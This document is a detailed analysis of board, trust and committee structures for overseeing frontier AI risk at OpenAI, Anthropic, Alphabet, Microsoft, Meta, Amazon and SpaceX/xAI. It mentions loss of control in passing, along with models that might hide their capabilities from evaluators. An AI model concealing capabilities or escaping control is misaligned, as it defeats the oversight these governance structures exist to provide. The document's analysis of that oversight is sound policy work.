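In November 2025 the committee had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brings it to five if nobody has left. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government from a conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses his advice on a subject he knows well.

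In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) discussed catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He also wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while his own committee's proceedings remain confidential.

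Christiano's arrival also met the agreements' one-year deadline for the foundation to have a second director who, like Kolter, was not on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from an advocacy campaign, counts 11 foundation directors, so nine still sit on both boards. If the foundation can remove a company director by a simple majority, it needs six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of the other directors to vote against a fellow member of the company's board.

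Sharing directors has an advantage, because people on the company's board hear about its plans early and can question its managers, whereas a wholly separate foundation board might know little. But the safeguards against divided loyalty are modest. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Most company directors must be independent of management, and the company's board itself judges whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

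Some of those interests are substantial. According to Not For Private Gain, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the safety committee in 2024, owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

The foundation itself also gains when the company does well. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost it about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. It will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which valued the company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would mean a value of roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private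 Gain argued that this reward could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only rule only partly guards against this, because the foundation spends its wealth on charity and a director could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves the mission.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she said it is hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also noted that such companies have to disclose little about their governance. Her assessment seems about right, because the documents give the foundation real power, but most of the people who hold it have a reason to use it sparingly.

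### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter have nearly the opposite worry, that a mission's guardians will use their power badly. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts the case behind their argument. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

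Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, after which the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. He argues that the restructuring leaves today's directors no more constrained than their predecessors. He concedes that "they're probably not going to do anything crazy" soon, but says a structure has to work for decades, with successors who may be less agreeable. Gioino's article includes no reply from OpenAI.

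The comparison with Ben & Jerry's fits the OpenAI of 2023 better than today's. Ben & Jerry's guardians were separate from Unilever's board, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board they are supposed to control, so the more immediate danger seems to be that they will be too timid. Fried's warning would matter more if the foundation appointed many more outsiders, as the advocates want. Even then, the lesson might be to give those outsiders staff and good information, because directors who understand the company are less likely to act rashly or lose a fight they start.

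### What a share offering could change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure lowered its share price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. There is no public sign that it has asked. Not For Private Gain found in September that the company's certificate of incorporation had not changed since the restructuring.

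Abolishing the halt power would breach the memorandum unless California agreed to amend it, but smaller changes would be easier. The foundation has to give notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days' notice and gives the attorney general no explicit veto. Material amendments to the unpublished contract only have to reach the attorney general "promptly". OpenAI could perhaps narrow the contract's working definition of a safety issue before any outsider saw the new wording, as long as this did not materially change the committee's authority. A public offering might help outsiders, since the prospectus would have to disclose to investors who controls the company and what could stop it from releasing a product.

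## What Anthropic's trust, founder share and charter provide

Anthropic has already published the kind of prospectus that OpenAI would need. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported that day, and the documents it filed beforehand settle several old questions about who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders in effect elect the other three. Outside shareholders can decide a seat only if the founders fail to agree among themselves.

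Anthropic rewrote its charter for the offering, so older accounts describe a previous version. Some of them put the shareholder majority needed to override the trust at 85%, a figure that may no longer apply. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, was a preliminary version. The final prospectus followed in November, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses it to explain the voting rights.

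### A majority that took until 2026

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it had already created Class T shares, which have no claim on profits and let the trustees elect directors. The number of seats the trustees controlled would grow over time and as the company raised money, and Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. Class T also entitled them to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. This gives them time to object or replace a director, but not the power to veto those actions.

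In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner. On April 14 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board (announcement reproduced in the newsletter Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). His appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time, two years and seven months after Anthropic made the trust public.

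By October the directors elected by the trust had lost their majority again. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed three of them: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected. Because the trust's fourth seat was vacant, the board could split three to three, and under the charter of the time ties were broken by the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to supervise.

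The new charter could also leave the trust without a board majority in another way. Zinner and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, both note that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval beyond the trustees' own choice. If the trustees could not get that approval, the seat would presumably stay empty and they would again have three directors out of six. The trust's right to elect "a majority" is considerably weaker if someone else can hold up the fourth seat.

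The trust also had two of its five positions open until October 2026, when Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of them. The other was still vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, so if the four split evenly, they could not fill the fifth position. Presumably they could not choose a director either.

### Five kinds of share

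Anthropic separates voting power from financial interest more thoroughly than most companies do. Three of its five share classes carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
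| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

In September 2026 Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve a single Class F share for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares the company issues, so the founders would win even if every Class A shareholder opposed them.

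The founders have to act together, though. The share belongs to a limited liability company whose initial members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Popular AI reports that when the founders still in the group have no majority for either side, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. For example, if the founders deadlock over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, Class F also splits 60 to 40 and the proposal passes with 60% of the total, so the public has in effect decided the matter. With all seven founders present, four can prevent a deadlock by voting the same way.

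Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power, held 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the offering, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. All of their stock is Class N, which keeps them out of general votes. Suppliers with large voting stakes could have pressed for faster launches, so the lack of a general vote removes one source of the commercial pressure that theories of mission drift predict.

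It does not change the suppliers' contracts, which the trustees do not sign. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, although Zinner points out that this does not show they have used those rights to apply pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Sharma, who has written a book on AI and boards, suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day launch delay before approving a launch. If Anthropic's payments fell evenly over the year, about $17.4 billion would come due in 90 days. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, so it could survive such a delay, though the delay would be expensive.

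### Who would win a dispute

If the trustees lose confidence in a director they elected, Class T generally gives them the right to remove that director and choose a successor, subject to the additional approval for one seat. Neither the founders' 50.1% nor the public's shares count in that election.

Removing Dario Amodei would be much harder. The trustees cannot vote him off the board, because he does not hold one of their seats. The board can dismiss him as chief executive, and four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three. But directors have their own legal duties, and the trustees cannot dictate their votes. Unless the directors already agreed to dismiss him, the trustees would have to replace some of them. Even then, he could remain a director with the support of the founders' share and serve alongside the new chief executive.

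In a dispute between the founders and the trust over a risky release, the founders would start with the advantage because management decides when to launch. According to Popular AI's account of Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and the company's safety policy requires their approval of certain risk reports when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' AI already poses. Otherwise they exert influence through the board, where they have the stronger position as long as all four of their seats are filled and their directors are willing to confront the chief executive. The founders would win a general shareholder vote on the dispute.

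After reading the October filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Class E would then matter far more than the phrase "limited matters" suggests. In 2023 OpenAI's staff revolted and helped Altman defeat the board. On Mowshowitz's reading, a similar alliance at Anthropic would have a formal way to overrule the trust.

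A formal vote has some advantages over a revolt. It gives employees who worry about safety a way to side with the trustees, and it prevents the founders from overruling the trust on their own. But many employees also own stock, and since November they have been able to see its market price every trading day. If a long delay lowered that price, they might be less willing to side with the trustees when the trust most needed their support.

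Outside shareholders would probably find it harder to end the trust now than in 2023. The original design let a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more. According to Fortune, Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, and the one key difference was that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

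That difference may have shrunk before the offering ended. The charter that loops described in early October contained no shareholder override. It allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Since the offering, the Class F share has also allowed the founders, when united, to outvote outsiders in any general vote. If the power to overrule the trust now lies with the founders and employees, as Mowshowitz argues, investors would have to persuade both.

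The outsiders might not gain much from ending the trust while the founders' share exists. Without Class T, the general vote would presumably elect all seven directors, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. The founders would gain power first, and investors who dislike a safety delay would benefit only if the founders disliked it too.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, by Reuters reporters on KSL, explains that once most of the founders have left and Class F has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. With seven seats, the groups would presumably have two, two and three members. If shareholders elected the whole board, they would need to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority. While the trust still elects four directors, shareholders could not gain a majority at all, so the trust will matter more after the founders leave than it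 does now. Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if someone not committed to the mission gained control of Class T.

### Who can take the trust to court

Rights on paper may need a court to enforce them. The 2023 design let the company sue to enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who had held enough equity for long enough, but it left the public guessing at how much and how long. The trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 gives numbers, which Sharma sets out:

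- An investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares".
- It must have held that much continuously for at least a year, and must keep holding it throughout the lawsuit.
- The count excludes shares that trustees own and the founders' Class F share.
- The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share each have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

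Leaving Class F out of the count helps investors, who would otherwise need a fifth of all Class A votes to reach 10% of the total. The threshold is still very high. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon's and Google's 28% should not count because it has no general votes, which leaves at most $1.08 trillion of voting stock. A tenth of that would cost up to $108 billion, more than the roughly $81 billion that the whole public offering raised before the underwriters' extra shares. Nobody who first bought shares in the offering could qualify before November 2027. If Amazon sold its stake to an unaffiliated investor, the shares would generally become voting stock, and the buyer would have enough to sue after a year.

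These limits apply only to lawsuits about the trust, and shareholders keep other remedies. Only the trustees, the company they watch, the founders and very large investors can enforce the agreement. An investor with $100 billion in Anthropic is more likely to sue trustees for being too cautious than for being too lax. None of these parties has the job of representing the public, whereas California's attorney general has that role at OpenAI.

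OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions is also stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's prospectus describes only the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, under which directors still weigh shareholders' returns. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argued that the filing gives the company "wiggle room" on its promise. Under Anthropic's rule, directors could certainly justify delaying a dangerous model, but they could quite possibly justify releasing it too.

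### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees in office at the offering cover most of this list. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including during the 2008 financial crisis, and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and the Great Depression. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence.

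None of them made a career in AI safety, the first item on the list. The trust once had a trustee who did, Paul Christiano, who was one of the first five and is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Stubbs comes closest to replacing him, since he can read technical evidence, uses AI in his research and has written about whether AI-assisted results are reproducible. But that experience falls well short of the expertise needed to tell whether a model is hiding its capabilities.

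When Bernanke joined in July, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects "workforces and economies around the world" (Anthropic, 2026). Those effects are serious, but they are mostly separate from loss of control or engineered pandemics. Bernanke's experience may be more relevant to those risks than her explanation suggests, because he has seen a whole industry underestimate a rare disaster.

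Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The other trustees make the appointments, so a trustee who displeases the chief executive does not depend on him for another year. The trustees must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. This notice gives her a chance to argue against a choice but does not by itself let her block it.

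Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of investors, but it has also given management more influence over nominations. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. Chairs usually have a large say over agendas, so the lead independent director, Hastings, may need to insist on time for subjects that management would rather postpone.

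Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. No public evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Barring trustees from joining the company for a year or two after they leave the trust would still protect it, because trustees who can hope for a well-paid post there are not fully independent of management, even if they own no shares.

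### What the board and trustees see

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its members at the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Narasimhan runs Novartis, and drug companies must complete long safety trials before selling a product, so he has useful experience for judging whether a company has tested enough. Running Novartis also limits his time for the committee. Liddell has experience in government. With only two members and no AI researcher, the committee will need help to challenge a technical report from management.

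KSL and Sharma don't mention any power for this committee to halt a release by itself, as OpenAI's committee can. Members of Anthropic's committee could ask the full board to intervene, and would already have two of the four votes they need. In its filing, Anthropic says it may delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use after assessing it. It describes these as case-by-case decisions, so the committee's influence probably depends on how early it hears about an assessment.

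The trustees are less directly involved in the tests. Kahn writes that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society. Under earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic also sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. These reports were a better way to inform the trustees than their general right to request information, although management wrote the reports.

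None of this shows how many hours the trustees spend on long-term risk. At least two of them run other organisations. A trust that met only once a quarter could entirely miss a decision made as quickly as OpenAI's on Astra. Advice also leaves little evidence of its effect. If Anthropic restricts a model after hearing from the trustees, outsiders can't tell whether the advice changed anything unless they know what management had already planned.

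The trustees have one regular place to speak in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with about two pages of commentary from the trust. The report assesses Anthropic's progress towards five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. The commentary could become good evidence of attention to long-term risk if the trustees used it each year to list the decisions they advised on and the occasions when management disagreed with them. Because Anthropic publishes the report, praise in the commentary should count for less than criticism.

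### Whether the trust has power

The best-known criticism of the trust is a forum post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked, because stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust and the company had not published the details. It also warned more broadly that a trust meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives is difficult to design and could turn out weak even if nobody sabotaged it. OpenAI's experience in 2023 had shown that the actual distribution of power in an AI company may not match its governing documents.

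Secrecy was still a fair complaint on October 22, 2026, when Bilanz published *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report by Theo Francis. Francis described an opaque trust that could fill the board and block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, the company filed the trust agreement. Publication weakens the strongest form of the criticism, because the documents give the trustees a real power that ordinary investors cannot vote away. But it does not answer the broader warning, because there is no public case of the trustees removing a director or forcing a decision that the founders opposed.

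In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and defended the stockholders' override as a safeguard against trustees who used their power badly. That is a reasonable answer to the worry raised by the Ben & Jerry's case. The founders' share serves a different purpose. In its filing, Anthropic justifies the share by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true of these seven people. But the share makes the company's protection from investors depend partly on the judgement of the executives whom the board is supposed to check.

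Mowshowitz's criticism is harder to answer with documents. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them leave, but he still thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to what leaders believe, since lawyers write it with lawsuits in mind. The trust's membership is better evidence, and it supports his criticism.

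The trustees' main job is to choose directors and notice when the company is abandoning its purpose, and people who have run large institutions may do that better than researchers would. They can also ask specialists to explain a test result. But trustees who have never worked on loss of control may not know which results to ask about, or may accept a confident answer too easily. They could remedy this by appointing another alignment researcher to the vacant fifth position, which Christiano once held, and they need nobody's permission to do so.

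## What Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX disclose about board oversight of AI risk

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX have no trust or foundation above their boards to protect a mission. Their directors answer to ordinary shareholders or to founders who hold most of the votes, and they oversee businesses other than AI, such as advertising, software, groceries and rocket launches. Because the companies' shares trade on US exchanges, they have to publish information about their boards that OpenAI can keep private.

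A committee's charter lists what the board has asked it to oversee. The annual proxy statement describes how the board oversees risk and reports how many times the board and its main committees met in the previous year, which is the nearest thing to a public record of how much time boards spend on their work. The annual report lists risk factors, which are dangers that could reduce the value of the shares.

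Companies write risk factors for investors, so these disclosures are a poor guide to how concerned companies are about long-term risk. Alphabet warned, in a passage that shareholders quoted in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), that its work on AI could lead to harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, copyright disputes, and privacy and security problems. Any of these could bring a lawsuit or a fine. The list does not name loss of control, which could only fall under the "other issues" at the end.

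### Alphabet's new risk committee

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Under its charter, published as *Risk and Compliance Committee*, the committee helps oversee the company's "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and its legal compliance. The charter does not mention AI or catastrophic harm.

Alphabet's committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. It periodically reviews with management whether the company has enough staff working on risk. OpenAI's published agreements don't promise its safety committee advisers or a budget, but they let it halt a release, a power Alphabet's charter doesn't give its committee.

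It is unclear how much responsibility the committee has for AI, if any, because one clause excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly, and Alphabet tells shareholders that the full board has ultimate oversight of AI strategy and risk. The company says the committee deals with AI-related risks "as needed". The full board probably discusses AI in general, and the committee takes up a particular problem once it has become a legal or reputational one. Long-term risk may not become a legal or reputational problem until something has gone badly wrong.

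Alphabet reported these meetings for 2025. Written consents are decisions that directors sign without meeting.

| Body | Meetings | Written consents |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 8 | 1 |
| Audit Committee | 13 | 8 |
| Risk and Compliance Committee (from October) | 1 | 0 |
| Compensation Committee | 5 | 18 |
| Governance Committee | 4 | 0 |
| Executive Committee | 0 | Not stated |

The committee had existed for only ten weeks by the end of the year, so its single risk meeting is not as bad as it looks. Its charter requires at least four meetings a year. The Audit Committee, which mainly oversees financial reporting, met more than three times as often as that minimum.

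The same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both committees. Washington also chairs the Compensation Committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. If Alphabet repeated its 2025 schedule with four risk meetings, she would have 30 board and committee meetings a year. Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering and biochemistry, is probably the director best able to question a report on biological weapons, but she is on neither committee. She could still attend, since Alphabet opens its committee meetings to all directors.

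Meeting counts don't show what directors discussed. Alphabet's board says that AI strategy comes up "regularly and extensively" at its full meetings. That is plausible, but much of the discussion may have been about financing data centres rather than whether people will keep control of future models. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, capital spending rose 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, and several of the shareholders who put proposals on the June 2026 ballot based their arguments on the data centres it was paying for.

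### Where the other companies put AI

Microsoft's charter for its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee assigns it to help the board oversee policies and risks concerning "responsible artificial intelligence". The same sentence also lists environmental sustainability, privacy, digital safety, antitrust, trade and national security.

Meta reorganised its committees in 2025. Its audit and privacy committee oversees accounting, the privacy programme, and product and regulatory compliance, while a separate committee covers risk and strategy (Meta, 2026). A dangerous frontier model could concern both committees, since it could be a compliance problem as well as a strategic risk. At Amazon, the committee that nominates directors also handles social responsibility, including human rights.

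| Company | Board body closest to AI risk | Wording closest to AI risk | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Full board; Risk and Compliance Committee "as needed" | Operational and reputational risks | Legal and policy risk, compliance, code of conduct |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Responsible artificial intelligence | Environment, privacy, digital safety, antitrust, trade, national security |
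| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee; Risk & Strategy Committee | Product and regulatory compliance | Accounting, financial reporting, privacy |
| Amazon | Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | Human rights and ethical business practices | Choosing directors, corporate governance |
| SpaceX | Full board | The company's most significant risks | Rockets, satellites, the social network X |

None of this wording mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. Microsoft's is somewhat better evidence of attention than the rest, because a committee with AI in its charter has to discuss the subject at some point. But "responsible AI" is a broad term that companies commonly use for fairness, privacy and transparency, so Microsoft's committee could fulfill its charter without discussing a risk such as an engineered pandemic.

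### Reviewers below the board

Managers make most decisions about individual models, and at Google DeepMind some of them work directly on long-term risk. In April 2025 the company described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses risks from artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads its work on responsibility, chaired the second council. Google's Frontier Safety Framework gives both councils a role in reviewing models that may be dangerous.

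These councils know far more about AI than Alphabet's risk committee does, but their leaders work for the company whose models they review. Those leaders answer to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who answers to Sundar Pichai at Alphabet. The risk committee's charter mentions neither council. It provides for management reports "as necessary or appropriate", so a warning from Legg's council might reach directors only if an executive passed it on or a director asked. But the charter also lets managers with authority over risk contact the committee at any time, so Legg could go to the directors himself if Alphabet counts him as one of those managers. Alphabet could easily remove the doubt about whether the AGI Safety Council's warnings reach directors by giving the council a standing item at two of the committee's meetings each year.

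Microsoft has described a similar arrangement, in which an Office of Responsible AI sets internal rules and reviews sensitive uses, and a Responsible AI Council brings together senior leaders under President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott. This puts safety questions before people who have the authority to act on them but are also among those with the most to gain from a successful product.

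Meta's board told shareholders that internal risk reviews are part of product development, according to Boardroom Alpha, a company that tracks corporate boards. The reviewers ultimately work for Mark Zuckerberg, who is chief executive, chairs the board and controls the shareholder vote. A reviewer who disagreed with him about a release could appeal only to directors he can replace.

### SpaceX and xAI's lost public benefit status

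xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, with a duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The merger with SpaceX, which took effect on February 2, 2026, therefore did not end xAI's public benefit status. It put the business under a parent that, in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), calls itself simply a Texas corporation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors can point to a public purpose when they defend an expensive delay, but SpaceX's directors have no comparable clause to cite.

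SpaceX does say a good deal about xAI's aims in the filing. It describes its Grok model as "truth-seeking" and expects companies with plenty of computing power to be best placed to "win the AI race". It also describes an engineering culture that deletes unnecessary steps, speeds up what remains and treats failure as a chance to learn. This has worked very well for rockets, because an uncrewed test vehicle can explode without hurting anyone and engineers can study the wreckage. The same approach is worrying when the risk is losing control of an AI system, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

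The legal risks get more space. Mike Swift, in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026), found "unvarnished disclosures" in the original filing about the legal and regulatory dangers surrounding Grok. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained that the filing omitted Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group worried about the value of xAI's assets. Departures on that scale could also affect safety, since a company that is replacing its engineers may lose the people who understood its controls.

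SpaceX's board has nine members, most of whom know Musk. The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* lists several of Musk's long-standing allies, along with SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, and Donald Harrison of Google, which competes with xAI. The outside directors receive no cash or shares for their work. This removes one financial reason to go along with management, but it also means they are not paid to spend long hours on a difficult subject.

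SpaceX's board has an audit committee and a combined committee for pay and nominations. SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026) requires at least three independent directors, subject to the transition rules for newly listed companies. SpaceX's *Compensation and Nominating Committee Charter* (2026) uses the exemption for controlled companies and does not require all committee members to be independent. Both charters took effect on June 11, 2026, so neither committee has a full year of meetings to report.

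Musk's pay gives a clearer idea of what the board wants from him. *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, by Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who head three large public pension bodies, cites press reports that in January 2026 the board granted him up to 200 million high-vote shares, which he receives if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a Mars colony of a million people. Up to 60.4 million more depend on other valuation targets and on running data centres in space. In terms of the earlier worked example, this is a very large *b*. The targets reported in the letter reward him for growth and for expanding AI computing, and none concerns model safety.

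Musk could replace the directors if they resisted him. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share offering, and his high-vote shares alone let him elect a majority of the board. Attention to long-term risk at xAI therefore depends more on Musk's judgement than on any committee charter.

### What shareholders have asked for

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, a group of investors asked the board for a charter change that would give the Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI and of AI risks to human rights. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education led the proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The investors complained that when Alphabet rewrote its charters in October 2025, it removed the oversight of civil and human rights that it had added in 2020.

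Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the whole board already oversees AI, that its directors have ample technical expertise, and that broad charters keep committees "nimble and flexible". The first argument has some merit, because a committee can give other directors an excuse to stop thinking about the subject. The argument about flexibility is weaker for long-term risk, because outside pressure will tend to draw directors' attention to present harms if they have no fixed agenda.

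The proposal won 3.73% of the vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, hold 52.7% of all votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the outcome was never in doubt. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how everyone else voted by assuming that holders of all the ten-vote shares followed the board's advice:

- Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the proposal, including abstentions.
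- The ten-vote shares account for 8.36 billion of these, which leaves 4.01 billion.
- The 461 million votes in favour are 11.5% of those 4.01 billion.

On the same assumption, a proposal that every other voter supported would have received only 32.4%. A proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1%, or an estimated 96% of the outside vote.

Most outside investors did not support the AI proposal, so it would have failed even without the founders' shares. But those shares may affect whether it can return to the ballot. US securities rules let a company exclude a repeat proposal that recently won less than 5% of the vote. The proposal won an estimated 11.5% of outside votes, but with the founders' shares counted, it needed about 15.4% of them to reach 5% overall.

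*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with a success before the vote, because Alphabet set up its new risk committee in October 2025. The proposal's 2026 text can't have led to the committee, because it criticises charter changes Alphabet made that same month and so was written after them. Earlier investor pressure might have contributed.

Outside investors had reasonable grounds for voting no. The Audit Committee already meets 13 times a year and consists mainly of people with financial experience, so it is an odd choice to oversee AI. Two other proposals on the ballot requested reports instead of a new charter and won more support. One on oversight of the data used in AI won 12.2% of the vote, or an estimated 37.6% of outside votes, and one on misinformation won 9.3%, or an estimated 28.6%. The misinformation proposal used the phrase "existential threat" to describe a threat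 to generative AI technology, not to people.

Amazon has no founder with a majority of the votes, but its board can keep proposals off the ballot. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, proposed a separate board committee on AI, and shareholders voted it down. The federation made a milder request in 2025, which also failed. It asked for an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees oversee AI's risks to human rights, according to the text reproduced by PRI, an investor network.

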